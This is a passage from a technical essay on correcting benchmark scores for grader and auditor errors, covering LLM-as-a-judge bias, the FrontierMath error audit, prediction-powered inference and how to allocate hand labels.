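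Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, did try that. The experiment compares two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge reads each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decides whether it leads to the correct answer. The answer key supplies the truth. Fiedler took the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and used them to correct both models' scores on the rest, as an evaluator might do when a new model challenges one with existing labels. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

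| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% | −24.2 points |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% | −4.7 points |

The corrected figures are medians over resampled data, so subtracting them doesn't give the exact differences reported. Gemma was the better model, but the corrected comparison puts it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 22 points behind.

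The main cause is the difference in sensitivity. The judge accepted almost all of Qwen's correct answers but only three quarters of Gemma's. When the formula contains Qwen's sensitivity, it treats Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as if they were mistakes. Fiedler derives the resulting bias for large calibration sets:

bias = [θ × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity] / J

Here θ is the new model's true accuracy, Δ is the new model's rate minus the old model's, and J comes from the old model. For Gemma, the formula gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] / 0.383, or about −46 points, which accounts for most of the 52 points by which the corrected score missed the true accuracy.

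Fiedler agrees with Lee and colleagues on the mathematics. He accepts that the estimator works if the judge's decisions depend only on correctness, and they acknowledge that length and style may influence a judge. They disagree about whether the judge's error rates stay the same when a different model writes the answers. Lee and colleagues assume that they do because the judge and its prompt stay the same. In Fiedler's biology experiment, the error rates changed even though the judge and prompt stayed the same.

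The experiment is a hard test, however, because the judge could not see the final letter and was a poor grader, with J ranging from 0.09 to 0.67 across four subjects. Some of the answers it rejected may also have deserved rejection, since it had to assess the reasoning while the key checks only the letter. A better grader would lead to smaller errors. But even with the worked example's J of 0.711, if sensitivity were five points lower for a new model that is right 75% of the time, the model's corrected score would fall by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

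Calibrating each model separately avoids assuming that a rate measured on one model holds for another, but it can still leave a lot of uncertainty. For Gemma in biology, J was only 0.094, and the separately calibrated estimate of the difference between the models had an interval from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with each model's own labels did correctly put Gemma ahead, although it overstated the lead.

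As another remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and combining the results. This should work if the judge's error rates differ between two models because of answer length, but an evaluator who doesn't know why they differ can't choose the groups.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing rates. That check is useful, but it can miss bias when sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions. For example, if a judge accepts five points more of both the correct and the wrong answers from one model because of that model's style, sensitivity rises by five points and specificity falls by five. J doesn't change, but the bias is 0.05/0.711, or 7 points. The evaluator should therefore compare the two rates individually. In Fiedler's mathematics results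 for Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in sensitivity did not. The models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, and the shared correction wrongly put Gemma 9 points behind.

Either check requires labeling some of the new model's outputs, so sharing a rate saves less labeling. A small check also can't rule out differences that matter. With 100 wrong outputs from each model and a specificity near 74%, the 95% interval for the difference in specificity extends about 12 points on each side of the estimate. For a model that is right 20% of the time, an undetected difference of 12 points would shift the corrected score by more than 13 points.

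### Effects on rankings

A correction that uses the same rates for every model never changes their order. If the evaluator applies one false-positive share to all of them, every score shrinks by the same proportion. Models at 80% and 78% move to 73.6% and 71.8%, and the gap narrows from 2 points to 1.8. With shared Rogan-Gladen rates, the 1 − specificity term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

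corrected difference = reported difference / J

Since J is below 1 for an imperfect grader, the gap widens, here to 2.8 points. This also explains the result of Fiedler's biology experiment, where the judge's raw scores already had the models in the wrong order and sharing the calibration multiplied the error by 2.6.

Separate audits can reorder models. Suppose the model at 80% has a false-positive share of 8% and the model at 78% has a share of 4%:

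0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6%

0.78 × 0.96 = 74.9%

The second model is now ahead. When J is positive, correction can reverse the order of two models only if the grader's sensitivity or specificity differs between them. In this example, the grader accepts 24% of the first model's wrong answers and only 12% of the second's (again assuming no false negatives). An evaluator who suspects that a leaderboard has two models in the wrong order must therefore label outputs from both.

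Confirming the swap takes many labels. If each share comes from 100 audited passes, the corrected difference of 1.3 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, even when the conclusion concerns only these 500 questions. For a 95% interval that excludes zero, the auditor would have to read about 320 of the 400 passes from one model and about 320 of the 390 from the other.

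## Errors in the hand labels

A larger audit narrows the interval around a corrected score, but every interval so far assumes that the auditor's labels are correct. Auditors misread questions, get tired and approve arguments they have only half followed. They also reject correct answers, for instance when the method looks unfamiliar. In the worked example, some of the 8 answers the auditor flagged may be right, and some of the other 92 may be wrong.

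### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Two rates describe an auditor's accuracy. The catch rate, c, is the share of false positives that the auditor flags. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of sound answers that the auditor flags by mistake. With the auditor in place of the grader, the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the real false-positive share, φ:

φ = (reported share − a) / (c − a)

If the auditor reports 8% but catches only 70% of false positives, the real share is 0.08/0.70 = 11.4% and the corrected accuracy is 70.9%. If the auditor catches everything but also flags 5% of sound answers, the real share is 0.03/0.95 = 3.2% and the corrected accuracy is 77.5%. The table gives the corrected accuracy for several combinations, all with 8 flags in 100:

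| Catch rate | No false alarms | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.6% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 70.9% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 74.7% |

Small false-alarm rates matter because most passes are sound. If 8 of the 100 are really wrong, an auditor with a catch rate of 70% misses 2.4 of them on average, and a false-alarm rate of 2.6% adds about 2.4 sound passes to the flags. The total looks right even though almost a third of the flags are mistaken. The problem grows with a better grader. If only one pass in 100 were wrong, an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about six.

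Auditing more of the passing outputs does not correct for errors in the hand labels. An auditor who read all 400 and flagged 32 as wrong would have no sampling error, but with a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 13 of those 32 outputs would actually be wrong.

The same formula adjusts the confidence limits. The exact interval for 8 in 100 is 3.5% to 15.2%. With a catch rate of 70% and no false alarms, the interval becomes 5.0% to 21.7%, and the corrected accuracy is between 62.7% and 76.0%. With a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the lower limit falls below zero, so the audit no longer shows that the grader made any mistakes. Even if every pass were correct, an auditor with these rates would flag 8 or more in 100 about 13% of the time.

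### What repeated checks have found

These adjustments need values for c and a, which few audits measure. Some benchmark makers have come close to measuring them by asking more experts to check questions and then looking into the disagreements.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says that one hired annotator wrote each question and a second answered it without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third annotator then answered a random 1,000 of these and disagreed with the first two on 56 (5.6%). OpenAI inspected these cases and attributed half to mistakes by the third annotator or the automatic grader, and half to real faults such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradict each other. It therefore estimated the dataset's error rate at about 3%.

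Accepting all of the third trainer's disagreements as correct would have doubled that figure. The 28 mistaken disagreements amount to a false-alarm rate of 2.9% on the 972 questions without a confirmed fault. If the auditor in the worked example had the same false-alarm rate and reported 8%, the real share would be 5.3% and the accuracy would be 75.8%.

However, the inspection covered only the disagreements. If all three trainers had taken the same wrong answer from an unreliable website, they would have agreed and the question would have counted as sound. The 3% is therefore better read as a minimum than a central estimate.

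Experts make more mistakes on harder material. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, specialists answered questions that others in their field had written. They matched the official answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist described having made a mistake, and counting those as agreements raises the figure to about 74%. The remaining 26% includes both faulty questions and mistakes that the specialists never recognised.

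Even experts who understand a proof may disagree about its grade. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade solutions to 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, giving each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. To check the grades, the researchers drew five graded proofs at random from each of ten models. They accepted 45 of the 50 grades, called four debatable and rejected one. The agreement is 90% (exact 95% interval 78% to 97%) if the debatable grades count as errors and 98% (89% to almost 100%) if they don't.

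This check tested the judge, so it does not measure the auditors' own error rate. It also gives little evidence about false positives, because a draw like this would contain only about 14 proofs with full marks, based on how many each model received. Four of the five disagreements concerned the three highest-scoring models, which supplied only 15 of the 50 proofs. This is weak evidence because the grouping was chosen after seeing the results, but the pattern would make sense if polished proofs were harder to grade than obvious failures.

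### FrontierMath: 5% estimated, 42% corrected

FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, allows a comparison between a small expert review and a later audit of the whole benchmark. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and a program checks the model's final answer. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors requiring correction in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7% and the share of problems with known, uncorrected errors as 2%.

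In spring 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the FrontierMath benchmark with the help of AI. According to a May 11 notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, about a third of the problems were flagged for fatal errors, and most of the flags were probably valid. Human review followed. The new version, released June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Its changelog lists 135 of the old version's 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

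| Basis | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Second expert reviews of a random subsample, 2024 | about 5%, later given as 7% |
| Known errors not yet corrected, October 2025 | 2% |
| Flags from the AI-assisted review, May 2026 | about a third |
| Problems corrected or removed, June 2026 | 42% |

Chance can't explain the difference. If 42% of problems had errors and the reviewers caught them all, they would find at most one flawed problem in a random sample of 20 about three times in 10,000.

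A change in the benchmark can't explain much of it either. FrontierMath grew after the first estimate, partly through the addition of 50 research-level problems known as Tier 4. But Epoch changed or removed 19 of those 50 (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so Tier 4 did not raise the overall percentage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a version from November 2024 with 180 problems. If only 7% of those 180 were faulty, about 96% of the 120 problems added later outside Tier 4 would have to be faulty.

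The definition of an error is harder to rule out. In 2024 it was an error "requiring correction". Epoch's 2025 account defines it as a fatal ambiguity in the problem, or a fault in the answer key or the checking program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors that the audit addressed "small but critical". The 2025 definition could include a missing condition that most mathematicians would have assumed, and the published totals don't separate such cases from wrong keys. Many of the errors clearly mattered, though, because scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while rankings stayed similar.

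The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If the definitions and problems were comparable, they caught one error in six, finding 7% when the real share was 42%. If an auditor with that catch rate reported 8% in the worked example, the real share would be 48% and the corrected accuracy about 42%. Other auditors may do much better, particularly on easier material, but an expert's approval does not show that the catch rate is near 100%.

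A reviewer reading a solution that took days to write probably checks whether each step looks reasonable but doesn't repeat the calculations. The reviewer may also make the same unstated assumptions as the author. Solving the problem from scratch is a stronger test, and by 2026 AI systems could do that for many FrontierMath problems. Models had already exposed some faults by accident. In January 2026 Epoch corrected a public problem after several models correctly answered the misprinted version.

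The underestimate also affected what Epoch concluded about AI. By October 2025, 165 of the 290 private problems outside Tier 4 had been solved by at least one model, leaving 125 unsolved. Epoch estimated that the share solved would level off below 70% with repeated runs. It allowed 10% for errors, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the other 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Epoch later changed or removed 128 problems from the same tiers. The totals do not show how many of the unsolved problems were among them, but faulty problems could account for much of what looked like a limit on the models. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers.

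### Rubrics and blinding

False alarms take less work to remove than misses. In the worked example, a second person can find the false alarms by rechecking the 8 flagged answers, but would have to reread the other 92 to find what the auditor missed.

A written rubric makes the labels more consistent and can separate debatable cases from clear ones. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied models that look for errors in mathematical solutions. They took 50 cases in which one of these models reported an error in a solution that human annotators had verified as correct. Using a rubric with four outcomes, they judged the report wrong in 41 cases and defensible on a stricter reading in 8, found that the annotators had missed a real error in 1, and labeled no cases unclear.

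Counting the defensible reports separately shows that 82% were plainly wrong and that a lenient reader could put the figure at 98%. Seven of the eight defensible reports were among the 20 that alleged a logical error, and none were among the 21 that alleged a mistake in arithmetic or algebra. A rubric for mathematics therefore needs the most detail on what counts as a gap in the logic. But only one author applied this rubric, so the study can't show whether a second reader would have sorted the cases the same way.

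Blinding means hiding information that could sway the auditor, such as the model's name or the grader's verdict. The ComBench auditors accepted a grade only if the judge's explanation was also reasonable, so a fluent explanation might have persuaded them to accept a grade they would not have given themselves. When an audit covers only passes, the auditor knows every verdict in advance. Shuffling in some fails, which the evaluator needs anyway to estimate the missed share, prevents this.

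A stronger form of blinding is to have the auditor answer the question before seeing the output, as SimpleQA's second trainer did. This works well for questions with one short answer but is slow for proofs and patches, where the auditor must still decide whether a solution that differs from their own is also valid. Blinding also can't make up for knowledge the auditor lacks.

### Two auditors

Two auditors who each read every answer and each catch 70% of the false positives will together catch 91% if their misses are unrelated. A third person, the adjudicator, then settles the cases on which they differ. But both auditors tend to miss the same subtle errors. If the second auditor catches only 20% of the false positives that the first one misses, together they catch 76%.

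The overlap between the two auditors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 8 false positives and the second finds 7, with 5 in common, and the adjudicator confirms all ten. The second auditor caught 5 of the first one's 8, or 62.5%. If the second auditor catches the same share of all false positives, the sample contains 7/0.625, or about 11, and the corrected accuracy is about 71%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Like the 91%, the estimate assumes that the two auditors' misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, the sample contains more false positives than estimated.

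Raw agreement between auditors is a poor measure of quality when errors are rare. The two auditors in this example agree on 95 of the 100 answers. But two people who flagged 8 and 7 answers at random would agree on about 86. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the auditors achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.95 − 0.861)/(1 − 0.861) = 0.64, which is much less impressive than the 95% raw agreement. Kappa still measures only consistency, so if both auditors approve a false positive, it counts as agreement. One GPQA question on quantum computing shows how this can happen. The first specialist praised the question, the second pointed out that its wording was wrong, and the published version still had that wording, along with a wrong coefficient.

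### Answers with known labels

An evaluator can measure how often the auditor rejects correct answers (false alarms) and accepts incorrect ones (misses) by mixing in answers whose correctness is already established. METR used human-written patches as known correct answers to measure false alarms.

Measuring the auditor's false-alarm rate takes many known sound answers. If the auditor approves all of 40 such answers, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 7.2%, and a rate that high could account for nearly all of the 8 flags in the worked example. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to approve about 300 in a row. Having someone recheck the flagged answers is usually a better use of time.

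Known faulty answers are more valuable, because a quick recheck won't reveal the errors an auditor missed. They are hard to make realistic, and if an evaluator plants obvious mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high for the subtle errors that get past a grader. Wrongly passed answers found in earlier audits are more natural, but they include only errors that someone was able to find. Planted answers also need to come from the same kind of task as the audited sample, because an auditor's catch rate on algebra is a poor guide to their catch rate on combinatorics.

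### AI assistance

A model can recheck every answer without tiring, but it may flag many correct ones as wrong. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested three open-weight models with step-by-step reasoning off. The models flagged 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of the correct solutions and caught 90.8%, 90.1% and 96.9% of the faulty ones, respectively. With reasoning on, the first two flagged only about 6% of the correct solutions.

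Suppose the first model, without reasoning, screened 100 answers graded as passes, 8 of them wrongly. It would flag about 24, including 7 of the 8 false positives. A person who reread those 24 and judged them correctly would find all 7 with about a quarter of the work. Reporting 24% as the error rate, however, would greatly overstate the true 8%. The model might catch a smaller share of errors in a real audit, because errors that have already got past a grader are probably harder to spot. Fully reading a random sample of the 76 unflagged answers would test this.

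The model's strictness can also change during the audit. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that models flagged correct solutions as faulty less often when the conversation already contained a finished audit and repair of another solution. The rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation of similar length. They detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell faulty solutions from sound ones, so the models had mainly become more lenient. An auditor should therefore start a new conversation for each answer and use the same instructions. Rates measured under one setup may not hold under another.

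It is also safer to label the answer before reading the model's comments. Otherwise the human label isn't independent, and a confident but mistaken objection could lead the auditor to mark a correct answer as wrong.

### When the answer is too hard to check

All these safeguards work only if someone can eventually establish whether an answer is right, which is becoming harder in mathematics. First Proof is a test in which AI systems attempt problems contributed by mathematicians. Scientific American reported that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review solutions to the second batch of problems, and one mathematician called grading them a "painful, thankless task". According to Harvard FAS, a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Referees noticed that some solutions had many citations for routine steps but less detail for the most difficult parts.

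When auditors can't follow a proof, they may catch few of its errors, and there is no reliable way to measure the share they catch. The evaluator can't assemble enough answers with known labels to test this, and two experts who can't follow the proof may agree only because neither sees an error. More time helps only if it lets the auditors work through the difficult steps.

One way to avoid errors in hand labels is to ask the model for something a program can check. Half of the ComBench problems also require an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program tests against the problem's conditions. On one of these problems, GPT-5.5 received 7 out of 7 for its proof but failed to produce a valid object. The program tests only the object, so it can't confirm the rest of the argument.

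Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so an auditor doesn't have to judge the reasoning. Someone still has to confirm that each Lean statement expresses the intended problem, but that takes much less work than checking a long proof and only has to be done once per problem.

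Where no such check exists, the auditor needs a third label for undecided answers. Suppose the auditor in the worked example finds 8 wrong answers, 80 right ones and 12 that nobody can settle. The false-positive share in the sample is then between 8% and 20%, and the corrected accuracy is between 64% and 73.6%. Adding the sampling error at each end widens the accuracy range to 56.7%–77.2%. Counting the 12 as correct, as the differential-testing audit of SWE-bench Verified did with its undecided patches, would hide that uncertainty.

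## Auditing passes compared with other uses of hand labels

An evaluator with time for 100 hand labels could label only passes, include some fails or outputs drawn from the whole benchmark, or use the time to improve the grader instead. In the worked example, reading only passes gives the smallest sampling error, but it misses any correct answers that the grader rejected.

### What 100 labels buy

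The simplest alternative is to ignore the grader. The evaluator draws 100 of the 500 outputs at random, grades them by hand and reports the share that are correct. If the true accuracy is 73.6%, the standard error is:

√(0.736 × 0.264/100) = 4.4 points

Auditing 100 passes gives half as much:

0.80 × √(0.08 × 0.92/100) = 2.2 points

(Allowing for the finite list would lower these to 3.9 and 1.9 points.)

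Most of the advantage comes from knowing how many outputs passed. A random sample of 100 contains 80 passes on average, but 74 or 86 would not be unusual, and the estimate rises and falls with that number because nearly all correct answers are passes. The grader has already marked all 500 outputs, so the evaluator knows that exactly 80% passed. Reading 80 passes and 20 fails removes this variation and lowers the standard error from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Reading 100 passes and no fails lowers it only slightly more, to 2.2.

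If every fail is wrong, the ratio of the two variances is simple:

θ(1 − θ) / [p²φ(1 − φ)] = (1 − θ)/(pφ) = 1/r

Here θ is the true accuracy, p the reported accuracy, φ the false-positive share and r the strict false-positive rate. The grader in the worked example passes 32 of 132 wrong answers, so each label on a pass is worth about four labels on random outputs (132/32). On VisualNeedle, where the strict rate was 6.1%, it would be worth more than 16. The advantage disappears as r approaches 1, because the passes then include nearly all outputs.

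The advantage also shrinks if some fails are correct. If 10% of them are, the true accuracy is 75.6%, and an audit of passes alone underestimates it by 2 points on average. Combining this bias with the sampling error gives a typical error of √(2.2² + 2.0²), or about 3 points, which is still less than the 4.3 points from grading random outputs. The two methods have the same typical error when about 18% of the fails are correct.

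A larger budget changes the comparison, because extra labels reduce sampling error but not bias. Auditing all 400 passes would still give an estimate 2 points too low. Labeling a random sample of 400 of the 500 outputs instead would give a standard error of about 1 point.

### Dividing the labels between passes and fails

Reading some fails removes the bias. If the auditor reads n₁ passes and n₂ fails, and ψ is again the missed share, the variance of the two-sided estimate is:

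p²φ(1 − φ)/n₁ + (1 − p)²ψ(1 − ψ)/n₂

The best split is the one at which an extra label would reduce the variance equally in either group. This happens when the labels are in the proportion:

n₁ : n₂ = p√(φ(1 − φ)) : (1 − p)√(ψ(1 − ψ))

Survey statisticians call this the Neyman allocation. A group should get more labels if it is larger or if its labels vary more. In the worked example, multiplying each group's share of the outputs by the standard deviation of its labels gives 0.80 × 0.271 = 0.217 for passes and 0.20 × 0.300 = 0.060 for fails, so 78 of the 100 labels should go to passes and 22 to fails.

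| Passes read | Fails read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.2 points |
| 78 | 22 | 2.8 points |
| 80 | 20 | 2.8 points |
| 95 | 5 | 3.5 points |

Missing the best split between passes and fails slightly barely increases the standard error. The best split has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 for reading only passes, but it doesn't require the auditor to assume that the fails were graded correctly.

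On a hard benchmark, most of the labels should go to the fails. If the model scores 30%, and 8% of the passes are wrong and 10% of the fails are correct, the best split of 100 labels is 28 passes and 72 fails. Even if only 2% of the fails were correct, the fails should still get more than half of the labels.

If fails take longer to check than passes, the auditor should divide each side of the pass-to-fail ratio by the square root of the time it takes to label one output of that kind. In the worked example, if a fail takes four times as long as a pass, the best mix changes from 78% passes to 88%.

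### Learning the shares from a pilot

The formula requires φ and ψ, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Auditors usually get rough estimates from a pilot, a small first sample from each group. Suppose the auditor reads 20 passes and 20 fails, and finds two wrong passes and one correct fail. The estimates of 10% and 5% imply a split of about 85 to 15. The pilot has already used 20 labels on fails, so all 60 remaining labels go to passes, and the audit ends with 80 passes and 20 fails.

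A smaller pilot can lead to a poor allocation of the remaining labels. With ten labels from each group, the auditor has a 28% chance of finding no wrong answers among the passes but at least one correct answer among the fails. The formula then treats the passes as error-free and assigns all 80 remaining labels to fails. The resulting estimate has a standard error of 6.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the grader. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), a paper on experiments run in two waves, identifies this weakness and considers a trimmed rule that limits how much the pilot can change the allocation. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that the method can do worse than an equal split when the two groups are about equally variable or when extreme outcomes are rare but influential. The second condition applies to grader errors, since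 most labels agree with the grader and a few do not.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026) recommend starting without a pilot and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Here that means 80 passes and 20 fails, which is nearly optimal. They tested sampling methods on collections that people had already labelled in full, revealing only the labels of the items each method selected.

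Their experiments also show that reusing pilot labels makes the estimate too low on average. If the auditor happens to find no correct outputs among the fails in the pilot, they read few more fails, and the estimate stays low. If they find several, they read many more, and the estimate moves back towards the true value. On one dataset, intervals that pooled the pilot and later labels in the ordinary way contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time instead of 95%.

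### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

The two-sided audit is a version of double sampling, which the statistician Tenenbein proposed in 1970. In double sampling, a cheap but fallible method classifies every item and an infallible one reclassifies some of them. Evans, Guttman and colleagues explain that the reclassified items supply both error rates, which earlier work had shown are needed to correct the bias. For pass/fail data, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the accuracy that makes the observed results most probable) is the familiar formula p(1 − φ) + (1 − p)ψ. Tenenbein draws the second sample from all items, whereas the two-sided audit samples passes and fails separately.

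Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the same two kinds of data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements, and they note that their estimator of an average matches the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. In a benchmark, it has three steps:

1. Average the grader's marks over all outputs, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.
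2. Label a random subset by hand, and subtract the grader's mark from the hand label for each output in it.
3. Add the average difference to the average from the first step.

Suppose the subset contains 80 passes, of which 6 are wrong, and 20 fails, of which 2 are correct. Each false positive contributes −1 and each false negative +1:

0.80 + (−6 + 2)/100 = 76%

The two-sided audit gives the same answer, 0.80 × 74/80 + 0.20 × 2/20 = 76%. The two methods agree exactly whenever the subset has the same proportion of passes as the whole benchmark. If the same errors had occurred among 85 passes and 15 fails, PPI would still give 76%, but the two-sided formula would give 77.0% because it adjusts for the excess of passes in the subset.

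A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ to control how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = average hand label + λ × (grader's average over all outputs − grader's average in the subset)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable λ guarantees that the estimate's variance is no higher than with hand labels alone. When the grader has already marked every output, the best λ is the share of outputs marked as passes that are actually correct minus the share of outputs marked as fails that are actually correct, here 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82.

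The table compares these uses of 100 labels when 8% of passes are wrong and 10% of fails are correct. It treats the 80% as exact because the target is the accuracy on these 500 outputs. It omits the finite-list correction.

| Use of 100 labels | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs, grader ignored | 4.3 points | none |
| Random outputs, Rogan-Gladen | 3.6 points | slight |
| Random outputs, PPI | 2.9 points | none |
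| Random outputs, PPI++ with λ = 0.82 | 2.8 points | none |
| 78 passes and 22 fails | 2.8 points | none |
| 100 passes | 2.2 points | −2.0 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator has a higher standard error because it divides by Youden's J. An evaluator who has labels for the model being evaluated has little reason to use it.

### The comparison at ICML 2026

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares these estimators in theory and in simulations. It also derives an estimator with the lowest variance that any standard method can reach in large samples. This estimator takes the share of correct answers among the hand-labelled passes and among the hand-labelled fails, and applies each share to all outputs with the same verdict. It then adds the average remaining error in the labelled subset, which is always zero for a pass/fail grader. For such a grader, when outputs are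 randomly chosen for labelling, the optimal estimator is therefore p(1 − φ) + (1 − p)ψ, the formula of the two-sided audit. The paper proves that a well-tuned PPI++ and the maximum-likelihood estimate are equally precise in large samples, that plain PPI is less precise, and that Rogan-Gladen is less precise still unless the judge is perfect.

The simulations used 2,000 outputs with about 20, 100 or 200 hand labels. True accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. Each combination was run 1,000 times with 90% intervals. Intervals from the judge's raw score often missed the true accuracy, while those from every correction contained it close to 90% of the time or more. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the intervals from PPI++ and the optimal estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. With a judge at 60% on both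 measures, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones. Such a judge is only slightly better than chance, however, and the differences are much smaller for the grader in the worked example.

The researchers also used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes. The researchers revealed 10% of them and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Across 1,000 random splits, the intervals from PPI++, maximum likelihood and the optimal estimator were 27 to 30 points wide, while PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide and Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96.

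The comparison omits the plain average of the hand labels. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the normal approximation gives a 90% interval only about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore appear to have saved no labels in this experiment, which is plausible because their sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 to 1.46. Evaluators should include the plain average before concluding a grader has helped.

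### Graders that give a score

Some graders return a probability instead of a verdict, which allows a finer division than passes and fails. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divided outputs into ten groups by the grader's score and applied PPI++ within each. On a set of 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings without the grader. (With a pass/fail grader, the only groups are the passes and the fails. All marks within a group are the same, so PPI has nothing left to adjust and the method becomes the two-sided audit.)

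Liu and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from grouping. They used ten score groups and hand labels for a quarter of each collection. After grouping, even the best possible linear correction reduced mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. For one question-answering system, skipping grouping made the error almost three times as large.

Using the grader's confidence to decide which outputs to read was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% in the worst case. In that case, the grader's confidence was almost total for its highest-scoring group, so that group received 5 labels instead of 25. People judged only 77% of the group's answers to be supported by their evidence. An auditor who skips the most confident passes could miss false positives in the same way.

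### The limit on savings for strong models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many hand labels a grader can save if the evaluator chooses the labelled outputs at random. Write ρ for the correlation between the grader's marks and the truth. Even with unlimited graded outputs, no unbiased method can make each label worth more than:

1/(1 − ρ²)

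In the worked example, when some of the fails are correct answers, ρ² is 0.58 and the limit is 2.4. This matches the table, where hand grading has 2.4 times the variance of PPI++.

Their main theorem limits ρ² to at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. Each label is then worth at most two ordinary ones. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge also makes ten mistakes. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. All the answers it passes are then correct, as are half of the 20 it fails, so a random label is worth 1.98 ordinary ones.

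High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a model were 95% accurate and a judge passed a random 95% of its outputs, the judge would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time and its score would be right on average. But its marks would contain no information about which answers were correct, so the evaluator would need as many labels as without the judge.

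Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU by replacing the answer key with another model's answers. The potential saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, it stayed below two for all six models. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the saving somewhat, but it was still less than a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

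The limit is less severe for graders with an answer key or good tests, because checking an answer is then easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. An evaluator can also exceed the limit by choosing which outputs to read. In the example with 1,000 questions, reading the 20 fails would give the exact score if the evaluator already knew that every pass was correct, but establishing that would also take labels. In experiments with leading models, Dorner and colleagues found that PPI rarely more than doubled the value of a label, even compared with ordinary stratified sampling.

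### Repairing the grader and regrading everything

An audit estimates how many passes are wrong but identifies only the wrong passes that the auditor read. Repairing the grader and rerunning it on every stored output changes individual verdicts, so the new grades can show which tasks a model failed and can serve as training data. Better tests helped AlphaCode's team remove most of its false positives, and adding SymPy to Minerva's grader recovered correct answers that had been marked wrong.

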